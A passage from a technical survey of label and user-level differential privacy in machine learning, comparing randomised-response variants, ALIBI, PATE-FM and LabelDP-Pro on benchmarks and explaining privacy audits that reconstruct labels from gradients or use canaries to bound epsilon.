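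Riya and colleagues study a system in which the server gives noisier updates less weight, so it has to know each client's epsilon. The server can use that epsilon to remove some of the noise, which raised the share of updates it correctly linked to the same client from 18% to 76%. A second model then sorts clients into groups, such as households that use most of their electricity by day or by night. These groups are broader than label counts, but they also describe a client's data as a whole.

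Clients with larger epsilons were more exposed, as the theory predicts. An epsilon of 1 for a client's whole update would limit accuracy to 58% with three equally likely groups, so the 41% is consistent with the guarantee. However, the epsilon covers only one round, and clients took part in five on average. At an epsilon of 8 per round, five rounds add up to 40 under basic composition.

Riya and colleagues propose a defence in which a trusted intermediary mixes parameters from clients with similar epsilons. The defence reduced the attack's accuracy to between 32% and 36%, which they describe as near random. The mixing preserves the sum of the updates, so the server could still try to estimate label counts for the mixed group.

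### Protecting everything a client contributes

Differential privacy can cover this case if the developer chooses a larger unit of protection. Under user-level DP, neighbouring datasets differ in everything that one user contributed. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) gives a version for advertising, in which neighbours may differ in the labels and sensitive features of any number of one user's examples. If an attacker starts with even odds on Ana's diagnosis, a user-level epsilon of 1 would limit the attacker's belief to 73%, however many readings she has.

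One way to get this guarantee is to limit the number of records per user and apply the group formula. With a limit of ten records and a target epsilon of 1, each record gets an epsilon of 0.1, and training leaves out 90 of Ana's readings. The alternative is to combine each user's gradients and clip the result to length C. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares the two and finds that combining gradients generally gives better models, especially at small epsilons. This is probably because training can use more of each user's data. Limiting the number of records requires fewer changes to existing software.

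The developer has to count users rather than records. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* warns that a proof that assumes each user participates in training only once does not apply if two different examples from the same user enter at different times.

Clipping each client's combined gradient, rather than each record's, increases the noise relative to the signal. Suppose 1,000 clients hold 100 records each, all gradients point in the same direction, and σ is 5. If each record's gradient is clipped to length C, the sum has a length of 100,000C and the noise has a standard deviation of 5C in each coordinate, or 0.005% of that length. If each client's combined gradient is clipped to C instead, the sum is at most 1,000C long and the same noise is 0.5% of it. The noise would be negligible if the clients were a million phones, but with ten hospitals its standard deviation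 in each coordinate would be half the length of the sum.

The extra error from protecting whole users is smaller in local differential privacy, where users add noise to their data before sending it. *Learning with User-Level Local Differential Privacy* (2024) finds that for many problems, protecting whole users gives nearly the same error bounds as protecting single items, with the same total number of samples. However, local noise already adds a lot of error when protecting single items.

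### When a proportion is a secret

A model that predicts a disease has to learn how common the disease is. If its probabilities are well calibrated, their average over the training population equals the share of positive labels. Anyone who can run the model on such a population can then estimate that share, and preventing this would make the model's predictions less accurate.

Record-level DP allows this kind of learning. Suppose 3,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have the disease, and the hospital publishes that count with enough Laplace noise for an epsilon of 0.5 per label. The published count is typically off by about two patients, so everyone learns that the share is 30%. But it reveals very little about Ana's result, which can change the share by only 0.01 percentage points.

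Whether the share of records with a given label is also a secret depends on whom it describes. If the client is one person's phone, the share of readings with a certain diagnosis describes that person, and record-level DP is the wrong guarantee. If the client is a large hospital, the share mainly describes a population. Ma and colleagues point out that disease frequencies can help officials allocate resources and predict epidemics, but could also help a malicious institution stockpile medicines and manipulate prices. Nakarmi and colleagues give the example of a retailer whose sales data reveals its most important products. These are reasons to protect an organisation's data as a unit, even if no individual label leaks.

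A share can also expose individuals when almost everyone in a group has the same label. If all 100 patients of a small clinic have HIV, anyone who learns the share and knows that Ana is a patient can infer her diagnosis. Record-level DP would hide whether Ana is an exception, but the attacker would guess "positive" either way. This raises again the dispute over whether a correct prediction is a privacy harm. A clinic that considers it a harm needs a guarantee that covers all its records together.

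### Repeat purchases and relatives' diagnoses

Related labels can reveal one another even when they aren't identical. Someone who buys the same brand every month creates a series of similar labels, and relatives often share inherited conditions. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* notes that protecting single examples may not be enough when one user's examples depend on one another. Wu and colleagues proved a limit on advantage for label DP, but it assumes that labels are independent given the features, so it doesn't cover these cases.

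The cost depends on how strong the correlation is. Suppose Ana's label is equally likely to be positive or negative, her sister has the same label with probability c, and each label has an epsilon of ε with a delta of zero. The output can then multiply the odds that Ana's label is positive by at most

$$e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{c\,e^{\varepsilon}+1-c}{c+(1-c)\,e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

If c is 0.5, the sister's record adds nothing, and an epsilon of 1 limits the attacker's belief to 73%. If c is 0.8, the limit rises to 83%. If the labels always match, the formula gives e^{2ε}, the same as for two records in a group, and the limit is 88%.

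Repeat purchases belong to one person, so user-level DP covers them, but it does not cover relatives. If Ana withdrew all her records, an attacker could still learn about her from her sister's. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) explains that group privacy is more general because it protects any set of m records, whoever they belong to. To guarantee an epsilon of 1 for any family of up to five people with one record each, a developer using the group formula would have to train with an epsilon of 0.2 per record, even for people with no relatives in the data.

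## Training on randomised labels

A company can limit what exposed gradients reveal about the true labels by randomising each label once, before training starts, and using only the noisy labels from then on. Everything training produces is post-processing of those noisy labels, so their epsilon covers each gradient, each message in split learning and the finished model, however many passes training takes. If Ana's label is binary and epsilon is 1, the platform can still recover her noisy label from her gradient with certainty, but that label matches her true one only 73% of the time.

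Researchers call this local label DP, because the data's owner adds the noise before sharing the data. The local guarantee implies the ordinary one for the trained model (*On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, 2025). Adding noise locally can also make split learning unnecessary. *Optimal Unbiased Randomizers for Regression with Label Differential Privacy* (Badanidiyuru, Ghazi and colleagues, 2023) describes a setting in which the label owner sends the feature owner a single private message, and the feature owner trains the whole model alone.

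As with GradPerturb, the guarantee fails if the true labels reach training by another route. For example, a feature like "number of earlier purchases" can contain information about old labels that has not been randomised.

### Randomised response with many classes

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 for surveys in which people might dodge a sensitive question. For a label y with K possible values, it releases a noisy label ỹ with

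$$\Pr[\tilde y=j]=\begin{cases}\dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}&\text{if } j=y,\\[2ex]\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Changing the true label changes the probability of any given noisy label by a factor of at most e^ε, so the randomisation gives the label ε-differential privacy with a delta of zero.

At a fixed epsilon, randomisation changes more of the labels when there are more classes. At an epsilon of 1, the true label is kept 73% of the time with two classes, 23% with ten and 2.7% with a hundred. Training can still work, because the true label remains the most likely one. Among 1,000 photographs of cats in a ten-class dataset, about 232 keep the label "cat" and about 85 get each of the other labels. Ghazi and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with labels randomised at this epsilon, and it classified 60.0% of new photographs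 correctly. At an epsilon of 3, which leaves 69% of the labels unchanged, accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 95.0% without privacy.

Noisy labels also distort predicted probabilities, especially for rare classes. If 3% of users buy something and epsilon is 1, about 28% of the noisy labels are "purchase", so a model trained on them without correction predicts far too many purchases. *Privacy Preserving Conversion Modeling in Data Clean Room* (2025) corrects this in the loss function. If the model predicts a purchase with probability p, and each label is left unchanged with probability q, the corrected loss compares the noisy label with pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A prediction of 3% becomes 28%, which matches the noisy data. The correction uses no true labels, so it causes no additional privacy loss.

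The same binary method can protect people who rate AI systems. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), the secret label is which of two answers a person preferred, and the training algorithm receives only the randomised preference.

Numerical labels need more care because noise can distort their averages. Badanidiyuru and colleagues give an example with labels of 0, 1 or 2 and two groups, whose average labels are 0.4 and 0.7. An earlier method, which keeps each noisy label as close as possible to the true one, moves these averages to 0.542 and 0.558 at an epsilon of 0.5. This nearly removes the difference between the groups, and more data would not restore it. Badanidiyuru and colleagues therefore require the noisy label to equal the true one on average, as GradPerturb's noisy labels do. This makes individual labels noisier, and in their example every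 released value lies outside the range from 0 to 2. The resulting models were still more accurate on several datasets. *RPWithPrior* (2026) instead draws noisy labels from an interval chosen using a private estimate of how the labels are distributed.

### A short list of likely labels

If the features already make most classes implausible, there is no need to spread the noise over all of them. Ghazi and colleagues' algorithm, randomised response with a prior, starts with an estimated probability for each class. It keeps the k most likely classes and applies randomised response to that short list. To choose k, it maximises

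$$w_k=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+k-1}\times(\text{total prior probability of the top } k \text{ classes}),$$

which is the chance that the released label is correct, if the prior is accurate.

Suppose a photograph has a prior of 50% for "cat", 40% for "dog" and 1.25% for each of eight other classes. At an epsilon of 1, a list of one class gives a 50% chance of a correct label, a list of two gives 66%, a list of three gives 53%, and the full list gives 23%. The algorithm therefore uses the list of two. If the photograph shows a cat or a dog, the algorithm outputs the true label 73% of the time.

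If the image shows a frog, the true label is not on the list, and the algorithm picks "cat" or "dog" with equal probability. The released label is then always wrong, but the guarantee still holds. The algorithm releases "cat" with probability 73% if the true label is "cat", 27% if it is "dog" and 50% if it is anything else. No two of these probabilities differ by more than a factor of e.

Sometimes the best list contains a single class. This happens whenever the top class is more than e^ε times as likely as the runner-up, which at an epsilon of 0.1 means only 11% more likely. The algorithm then releases the top class without using the true label. Models trained with a good prior can therefore stay accurate at very small epsilons, because most of their training labels come from the prior. If the prior comes from private labels, as with Ghazi and colleagues' noisy counts for groups of similar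 photographs, the counts use up part of epsilon.

A bad prior can prevent the algorithm from ever outputting some classes. Liu and Ding (2026), in *BlockRR*, tested it on a version of CIFAR-10 with six common classes and four rare ones that together made up 15% of the images. With one prior for the whole dataset and an epsilon of 2, the formula for w_k gives a list of exactly the six common classes, so the algorithm never outputs a rare one. Accuracy averaged over the ten classes was 50.1%, compared with 76.0% for ordinary randomised response.

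Liu and Ding's alternative, BlockRR, treats common and rare classes differently but can still output the rare ones. It reached 74.0% on the same measure. Its overall accuracy was 78.9%, against 78.7% for ordinary randomised response, a smaller difference than the variation between runs. Ghazi and colleagues use a separate prior for each example, which can put a rare class on the list when the picture resembles that class, so their method may suffer a milder form of the collapse that Liu and Ding found.

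### Training in stages

When no prior is available, Ghazi and colleagues build one during training:

1. They divide the examples into parts, without looking at the labels.
2. They apply ordinary randomised response to the first part and train a model on the result.
3. They use that model's predictions as priors for the second part, randomise its labels with short lists, and train a new model on all the noisy labels so far.
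4. They repeat the third step for any further parts.

The algorithm uses each true label only once, in the stage that handles its part of the data, so the epsilons do not accumulate across stages. Ghazi and colleagues prove that a single epsilon covers all the noisy labels and the models from every stage. In split learning, the platform could therefore see every intermediate model under the same guarantee.

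On CIFAR-10, a second stage raised accuracy from 60.0% to 63.7% at an epsilon of 1 and from 82.4% to 86.1% at an epsilon of 2. A third stage usually added one or two points, and stages beyond the fourth brought diminishing returns on some datasets.

### Denoising without spending epsilon

Randomised response outputs a single label, which discards information. ALIBI, a method from *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021), keeps more of it. The method writes each label as a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, then adds independent Laplace noise with scale λ = 2/ε to every entry. Changing the label changes two entries by 1 each, so this scale gives ε-label differential privacy with a delta of zero. The guarantee covers the noisy vector and everything computed from it, including gradients and messages.

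ALIBI then cleans the vector during training with Bayes' rule. The model's current prediction r serves as the prior, and the probability of class c given the noisy vector o is

$$\Pr[c\mid o]\;\propto\; r_c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac1\lambda\sum_k\big|o_k-\mathbf 1[k=c]\big|\Big),$$

where the last term is 1 for class c and 0 for the others. The model trains on these probabilities instead of a single label.

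In the example of Ana's biopsy, the classes are "negative", "borderline" and "positive", and her true vector is (0, 0, 1). At an epsilon of 2, the noise might turn it into (0.4, −0.3, 0.8). If the model gives the classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, Bayes' rule raises "positive" from 10% to 23%. Later in training, the model might give "positive" 40% and the others 30% each, and the same noisy vector would then raise "positive" to 67%. ALIBI can repeat this update at every step because the update doesn't use the true label again.

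In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) use the same freedom more simply. They train a model on noisy labels, keep only the examples where its prediction agrees with the noisy label, and train again on those. If binary noisy labels are right 62% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then the labels they agree on are right 87% of the time.

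Retraining raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 6.4 percentage points at an epsilon of 3, and on a set of news articles by 11.7 points at an epsilon of 0.5. The method depends on well-separated classes, because otherwise the first model's predictions are not much better than the randomised labels it was trained on. In a simulated example by Das and colleagues, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 98% when two groups were clearly separated, but did not improve it when the groups were close together.

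### Labels by a vote of teachers

Malek and colleagues' other method, PATE-FM, leaves the labels intact and adds noise to a vote. It divides the labelled examples among many models, the teachers, and trains each on its own share. The teachers then vote on labels for a small number of examples used to train a final model, the student. For each example, the algorithm counts the votes, adds Gaussian noise and checks whether the leading class has enough support. If it does, the algorithm adds fresh noise to the counts and labels the example with the class that then has the highest count.

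Only one teacher has Ana's label, so changing it can change at most one vote per request. Label DP treats the features as public, so every teacher and the student can use all of them. They train with FixMatch, which learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones by encouraging the same prediction for mildly and heavily altered copies of an image.

On CIFAR-10, each of the 800 teachers had about 62 labels, and their combined vote was 60.8% accurate. The student received only 250 of their answers but learned mostly from the images themselves, and it reached 86.9% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.29 and a delta of 10⁻⁵.

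Epsilon covers the noisy answers and the student, but not the teachers or the exact vote counts, which depend on true labels. PATE-FM therefore needs a trusted party that can train the teachers in private. If a company trained them through ordinary split learning, the returned gradients would expose the labels.

### Projecting noisy gradients

At small epsilons, randomising every label separately loses a lot of information. Suppose the task is to count the positive labels among 10,000 people with an epsilon of 0.1. If each label is randomised separately, the estimated count has a standard error of about 1,000. If a trusted party counts the true labels and adds Laplace noise to the total, the standard error is about 14.

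DP-SGD has this advantage because it adds noise to a sum of gradients, but it also protects the features, which label DP does not require. *LabelDP-Pro* (Ghazi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the public features to remove some of DP-SGD's noise. At each step, it takes the noisy gradient from DP-SGD and computes the gradient of each example in a batch under every possible label. A batch of 1,024 images with ten classes gives 10,240 candidate gradients. The true average gradient must be close to some weighted average of these candidates, so the method replaces the noisy gradient with the nearest such average.

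This projection discards noise in directions that no set of labels could have produced. Discarding it does not reduce privacy, since an attacker who knows the features could do the same calculation. The earlier analysis of a single noisy step showed that noise in those directions does not hide the label, but it does disturb training.

The candidates must come from a separately drawn batch. If they came from the batch used to compute the noisy gradient, the result could reveal whose data was in that batch, which would invalidate privacy accounting that relies on secret sampling. On handwritten digits at an epsilon of 0.1, DP-SGD alone was 85.6% accurate. Projecting with a separate batch raised accuracy to 91.1%, while projecting with the same batch and adding more noise to compensate for the lost secrecy lowered it to 65.9%.

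Mahloujifar and colleagues instead split the loss into a part that depends on the label and a part that does not, and treat the second part as public because the features are known. For logistic regression, this reduces the bound on each record's private influence by a factor of √2, so the same epsilon requires less noise.

LabelDP-Pro assumes a trusted trainer who holds both the features and the true labels. Epsilon covers the noisy gradients and the model, but not the per-example gradients before they are summed. The method therefore does not protect the labels of a company that sends those per-example gradients to a platform in split learning.

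### Accuracy at the same epsilon

Ghazi, Huang and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with a small network. The table gives accuracy on new photographs, where random guessing scores 10%.

| Reported epsilon | Randomised response | Two-stage training | ALIBI | DP-SGD | LabelDP-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 9.9% | 24.6% | 27.0% |
| 0.2 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 17.9% | 29.8% | 30.8% |
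| 0.5 | 10.0% | 35.8% | 34.4% | 36.9% | 40.2% |
| 1 | 17.0% | 60.9% | 51.3% | 43.5% | 44.8% |

Adding noise to the gradient sum works better than adding it to the labels at small epsilons, but worse at larger ones. In tests by Ghazi, Huang and colleagues, randomised response began to outperform LabelDP-Pro, which adds noise to the sum, at an epsilon of roughly 1.0 to 1.4, depending on the number of classes and on delta.

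Randomised response can probably do better than the 17.0% figure. Two-stage training, which begins with randomised response on only 40% of the data, reached 60.9%. Ghazi and colleagues themselves reported 60.0% for randomised response in 2021, using a larger network. Matching epsilon is not enough for a fair comparison if the networks and the tuning differ.

The epsilons may not be directly comparable either. If LabelDP-Pro's epsilon is calculated for removing a record, as is usual for DP-SGD, its epsilon for changing a label could be about twice the reported value. Delta is also zero for the methods that randomise labels directly, but not for DP-SGD, PATE-FM or LabelDP-Pro.

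Pre-training on unlabelled images makes a far larger difference than projection does. In the next comparison, every method except PATE-FM used a network pre-trained on the CIFAR-10 images without their labels. PATE-FM's results come from Malek and colleagues.

| Reported epsilon | Randomised response with a prior | PATE-FM | DP-SGD | LabelDP-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70.8% | – | 85.1% | 85.5% |
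| 0.18 | 76.8% | 73.4% | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| 0.29 | 76.8% | 86.9% | 87.0% | 87.2% |
| 0.5 | 78.1% | – | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| 1.6 | 83.1% | 93.7% | 87.2% | 87.7% |

At these epsilons, projection improves on DP-SGD by half a percentage point or less. It is also slower. In the tests with the small network, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 493 seconds with LabelDP-Pro, 129 with DP-SGD and 34 with randomised response.

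More recently, Kalemaj and colleagues trained models on half of CIFAR-10 and also found that unlabelled data or an outside prior matters most when epsilon is small. At an epsilon of 1, accuracy was 60.4% with randomised response, 87.9% with a prior from a model trained on other images, and 91.3% with PATE-FM. At an epsilon of 10, all three were between 91% and 93%.

With 100 classes, useful accuracy requires a much larger epsilon. The next table gives results for CIFAR-100, where training without privacy reaches about 76% to 79%. Malek and colleagues compared ALIBI with Ghazi and colleagues' published figures, using the same type of network.

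| Epsilon | Labels that survive randomised response | Randomised response | Two-stage training | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 21.0% | 28.7% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 36% | 46.3% | 50.2% | 65.0% |
| 5 | 60% | 61.4% | 63.5% | 69.0% |
| 6 | 80% | 68.3% | 70.6% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 97% | 73.6% | 74.1% | 74.4% |

ALIBI is clearly ahead at the smaller epsilons, although it did worse than two-stage training on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 1 in the earlier comparison. Its published epsilons also exclude the privacy loss from tuning the settings.

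PATE-FM does badly with 100 classes because each teacher has few examples per class and the student needs many more answers from the teachers. To reach 69.9% accuracy, Malek and colleagues used 20 teachers and 9,400 answers, and the proven epsilon was 715, too large to be a practical guarantee. ALIBI reached 71.4% at an epsilon of 6.3. PATE-FM also needed 1,000 to 1,500 times as much computation as ALIBI.

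For convex problems, a simpler class than neural networks, Ghazi and colleagues prove that randomised response adds an error of at most about K/(ε√n), where K is the number of classes and n is the number of records, regardless of the number of parameters. Keeping this bound the same requires four times as many records if epsilon is halved, and a hundred times as many if there are ten times as many classes. They did not prove that the dependence on K is unavoidable.

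### Several labels from one person

The loss of accuracy from noisy labels rises quickly when the guarantee has to cover all of a user's data, because randomised response has to divide epsilon among the user's labels. DP-SGD and LabelDP-Pro can instead clip each user's combined gradient.

Ghazi, Huang and colleagues tested this on advertising data from Criteo, predicting which clicks led to a sale. The table gives the model's AUC at a user-level epsilon of 1. Without privacy, the AUC was about 0.82.

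| Examples per user | Randomised response | DP-SGD | LabelDP-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.789 |
| 5 | 0.638 | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| 10 | 0.605 | 0.712 | 0.768 |

Projection helps much more here than on photographs. With two examples per user, randomised response overtook LabelDP-Pro only at an epsilon of 5, scoring 0.804 against 0.793. An advertiser that wants strong protection for each user therefore has a reason to find a trusted trainer. If it trusts nobody with its labels, it has to accept a weaker model or a larger epsilon.

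### When the features are not public

All these methods gain accuracy over ordinary DP-SGD by assuming that training inputs are "non-sensitive", as *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) describes them. The assumption suits a platform that already holds the features. It is riskier for a hospital that publishes its model, because the guarantee does not stop the model from revealing a patient's age or reason for referral.

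A feature can also reveal the label. If Ana's record lists a cancer drug, a model that reveals the drug nearly reveals her biopsy result, even if the hospital randomised the label. The hospital would have to remove that feature or use record-level DP, which usually reduces accuracy more than randomising the labels does.

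## Measuring label leakage by audit

A privacy audit runs an attack on a training algorithm and converts the attack's success into a lower bound on the algorithm's true epsilon. If the lower bound is higher than the reported epsilon, the guarantee is false. If it is lower, the audit still doesn't prove the guarantee, because a stronger attack might give a bound above the reported epsilon.

### From an attack's errors to a lower bound

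Let D and D′ again differ only in Ana's label, and let p and p′ be the probabilities that the attack answers "positive" after training on each. Rearranging the definition of differential privacy gives

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\log\frac{p-\delta}{p'} .$$

Suppose an auditor trains 200 models on each dataset with a negligible delta, and the attack answers "positive" for 180 models trained on D and 20 trained on D′. The ratio is 9, so epsilon appears to be at least 2.2. To allow for chance, auditors usually replace the observed rates with the ends of confidence intervals. The auditor can be 95% confident that p is at least 85% and p′ is at most 15%, which gives a lower bound of 1.7. A developer who had reported an epsilon of 1 for a change of label would need to look for a mistake.

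*UniAud* (2025) points out that the number of observations limits the epsilon an audit can report, even when every guess is correct. With 200 models per dataset and no errors, the lower bound on epsilon at 95% confidence is about 4.0. Confirming an epsilon of 8 would take about 11,000 models per dataset. An audit that reports 4 for a claimed epsilon of 8 may therefore have used an attack that made no errors.

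### Solving a batch for its labels

The sign rule reads a label from the gradient of a single example. Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Gradient Attacks with Strong DP-SGD Lower Bounds for Label Privacy*, recover every binary label in a batch from the summed gradient. Each example contributes its error r_i − y_i times v_i, the gradient of its score, so the sum is

$$g=\sum_i (r_i-y_i)\,v_i=Ve,$$

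where V is a matrix with the vectors v_i as its columns and e is the list of errors. An attacker who knows V has a system of linear equations with one unknown per example. Least squares gives the solution

$$e=(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}g .$$

A negative error means a positive label. Without noise or clipping, the answer is exact if no v_i is a linear combination of the others, which requires at least as many parameters as examples.

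Suppose that a batch contains only Ana and Ben, with v = (2, 1) for Ana and (1, 3) for Ben. Ana is positive and the model gives her a probability of 0.6, so her error is −0.4. Ben is negative with a probability of 0.2, so his error is 0.2. The attacker sees only the sum, (−0.6, 0.2), and solves

$$2e_{\text{Ana}}+e_{\text{Ben}}=-0.6,\qquad e_{\text{Ana}}+3e_{\text{Ben}}=0.2 .$$

The first equation gives e_Ben = −0.6 − 2e_Ana. Substituting this into the second gives −5e_Ana = 2, so Ana's error is −0.4 and Ben's is 0.2, and the signs of these errors reveal both labels.

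Adding Chloe, who is negative, with v = (1, 1) and a probability of 0.3, changes the sum to (−0.3, 0.5). Two equations can't determine three unknowns on their own, but an attacker who knows the model can compute each prediction, which leaves only two possible errors per person: −0.4 or 0.6 for Ana, −0.8 or 0.2 for Ben, and −0.7 or 0.3 for Chloe. Of the eight combinations, only the true one and the one with all three labels reversed match the first coordinate of the sum. The reversed labels would make the second coordinate −2.5 instead of 0.5, so the attacker again recovers every label. Yuan and colleagues' method does not use the predictions this way.

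For the last layer's weights, v_i is the list of activations entering that layer. One layer earlier, Yuan and colleagues use the weights leading into a single neuron. The attacker then knows v_i only up to a constant that may be positive or negative, which leaves two opposite sets of labels. An attacker who knows whether positives are the minority can tell which set is right. If the network uses ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs, the chosen neuron may be inactive for some examples, and its weights then carry no information about those examples' labels.

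A malicious attacker who supplies the features needs only the first layer's gradient to recover the labels. The attacker constructs different inputs that all produce the same values in the next layer, so the rest of the network is irrelevant to the equations.

### A lower bound calculated from the noise

DP-SGD adds noise with a standard deviation of σC to each coordinate of the sum. After the attacker solves the equations, the noise in example i's error has a standard deviation of

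$$\tau_i=\sigma C\sqrt{\big[(V^{\top}V)^{-1}\big]_{ii}} .$$

Yuan and colleagues can therefore calculate the attack's success directly, without training hundreds of models. For each example, they clip the gradients and solve for the error twice, once with the true label and once with that label flipped. Call the two results e_i and e′_i. For a positive example, the lower bound is

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\log\frac{\Phi(-e_i/\tau_i)-\delta}{\Phi(-e'_i/\tau_i)} ,$$

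and for a negative one the signs inside Φ are reversed. The audit reports the largest value in the batch.

For Ana and Ben, suppose the two weights are the whole model, σ and C are both 1, and δ is 10⁻⁵. Ana's gradient has a length of 0.89, so clipping does not change it. With a negative label, it would have a length of 1.34, and clipping would shrink her error from 0.6 to 0.45. The noise in her solved error has a standard deviation of 0.63. The attack outputs "positive" 74% of the time if her label is positive and 24% if it is negative, which gives a lower bound of 1.12 on ε.

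The attack weakens the audit by answering "positive" whenever the solved error is below zero. If the auditor instead counts only solved errors below −2, the lower bound rises to 4.6, although the training is the same. Such errors occur in 0.57% of runs if Ana is positive and 0.0055% if she is negative. The new bound is still below the proved epsilon for a change of label in one such step, which is about 10.0.

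### Why a longer clipping length looked safer

Yuan and colleagues tested their audit on two datasets. The labels were cervical cancer biopsy results in one and whether bank customers subscribed to a product in the other. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. As expected, the measured leakage fell as the noise multiplier rose.

Gradients for the last layer consistently leaked more than those for the layer before it. Yuan and colleagues explain that the earlier gradients contain an extra factor, the weight connecting the chosen neuron to the output. With 200 neurons, that weight starts out between about −0.07 and 0.07, so the signal is much smaller while the noise is the same. But an attacker who can see the whole layer has no reason to use only one neuron. If half the neurons are active for an example, their combined signal is about ten times as strong as that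 of one typical active neuron. The difference between the layers is therefore partly due to the choice of a single-neuron attack.

They also found that increasing C lowered the measured leakage but left the reported epsilon unchanged, for the reason illustrated by the batch with Ana and Ben.

| Clipping length C | "Positive" answers if Ana is positive | "Positive" answers if Ana is negative | Lower bound on epsilon |
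|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76% | 24% | 1.15 |
| 1 | 74% | 24% | 1.12 |
| 10 | 53% | 46% | 0.13 |

As in the earlier three-class example, raising C adds noise without lengthening gradients that are too short to be clipped. At C = 0.1, clipping shortens Ana's gradient under either label, so the signal and the noise shrink together. At C = 10, clipping changes neither gradient, and the noise is ten times as large as at C = 1. Epsilon stays the same because it must also cover records with much longer gradients.

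Yuan and colleagues recommend the largest C at which the model still performs well. This can protect typical records, although it adds more noise in training. It does not improve the guarantee for an unusual patient with a very long gradient.

On the bank data, the lower bound on epsilon was 0.033 with one batch and 0.091 with 80 batches, while the proved epsilon was 282.24, which guarantees almost no privacy. The 0.091 doesn't show that the labels are almost perfectly private, as a guarantee of that size would, because the audit uses each label in only one noisy gradient and the attack uses only the sign of the solved error. An attacker who combined the gradients from many passes could learn far more than the audit measured. The proved epsilon is so large that it probably covers the whole training run.

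### Canaries with random labels

Many algorithms have no such formula, and training hundreds of models takes a lot of compute. An auditor can instead test many labels in one training run, but then has to separate what the model leaked about the labels from what the features already predict. Malek and colleagues solved this by assigning random labels to canaries, records that an auditor plants in the training data to see whether the model memorises them.

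For each canary, the auditor picks two possible labels, tosses a coin to decide which one to train on, and asks the attacker to identify the chosen label. The toss doesn't depend on the features, so, as Kalemaj and colleagues explain, an attacker without the model would be right half the time. If delta is zero and the attack is right with probability a, epsilon for a change of label is at least log(a/(1 − a)).

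Facebook Research's *label_dp_antipodes*, the code for Malek and colleagues' work, includes an option to train with 1,000 mislabelled canaries. If an attack identified 700 of the labels correctly, the lower bound on epsilon at 95% confidence would be about 0.73, rising to 5.8 if it identified all of them. This calculation treats the guesses as independent, a simplification, because all the canaries influence the same model.

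Experiments by Malek and colleagues suggested that ranking algorithms by proved epsilon can favour a less private algorithm because its proof is tighter. For instance, PATE-FM may not leak more than ALIBI on CIFAR-100, even though its proved epsilon is 715 and ALIBI's is 6.3.

Mislabelled canaries are useful for finding the worst case, because a model can fit them only by memorising them. But a developer has to alter the training data to add them, which Kalemaj and colleagues describe as costly in large production systems, and too many canaries can make the model worse. The audit also measures leakage from the planted records, so ordinary customers' labels may leak less.

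### Two measures of reconstruction advantage

Busa-Fekete and colleagues measure leakage for ordinary records in two ways. Their additive advantage is the gain in accuracy over the best guess from the features, as before. Their multiplicative advantage is the change in the log-odds of a label when the attacker sees the privacy method's output:

$$\log\frac{\Pr[\text{positive}\mid\text{features, output}]}{\Pr[\text{negative}\mid\text{features, output}]}-\log\frac{\Pr[\text{positive}\mid\text{features}]}{\Pr[\text{negative}\mid\text{features}]} .$$

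Label DP with a delta of zero limits this change to ε in either direction, and every noisy label from binary randomised response reaches that limit.

The multiplicative and additive advantage can differ greatly. A common alternative to adding noise is to divide users at random into groups, called bags, and publish only the share of positive labels in each bag. If 3% of users click and each bag contains eight users, 78% of the bags contain no clicks, and a published share of zero reveals the label of everyone in them. The multiplicative advantage in these bags is infinite, but the additive advantage is almost zero because the attacker would have guessed "no click" anyway.

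Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared bags, bags with noise added to the share, and randomised response on synthetic data and two real datasets, the fairly balanced Higgs and KDD12, which has few positive labels. They trained models on the protected labels and compared the methods' advantage at similar model quality. The methods were similar by the additive measure, but randomised response gave the best trade-off by the multiplicative measure, and the gap was larger on KDD12. This held even though they used the 98th percentile of the multiplicative advantage to exclude infinite cases.

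They conclude that differentially private methods match or beat plain aggregation. Aggregation therefore offered little in return for giving up a guarantee, even on measures designed for average users.

Calculating these advantages requires an estimate of how well the features predict each label. Busa-Fekete and colleagues get this estimate from a classifier trained without privacy protection. They warn that the results will be wrong if the attacker has substantial extra information or if other releases use the same data. The measures also don't directly give a lower bound on epsilon, because each record has a different baseline.

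### Real labels against simulated ones

Kalemaj and colleagues, who work at Meta, devised an audit that leaves the training data unchanged and gives every ordinary record a baseline of one half. It has four steps:

1. The auditor trains the model as usual on the real labels.
2. A second model, the proxy, predicts probabilities for each record's label, and the auditor draws a simulated label from them.
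3. The auditor tosses a coin for each record and shows the attacker either the real or the simulated label.
4. The attacker uses the trained model to guess which one it is, or abstains.

The proxy must not have been trained on the labels under test. A company that trains continuously can use an earlier version of its own model as the proxy and audit the newer data, so the audit requires no additional training.

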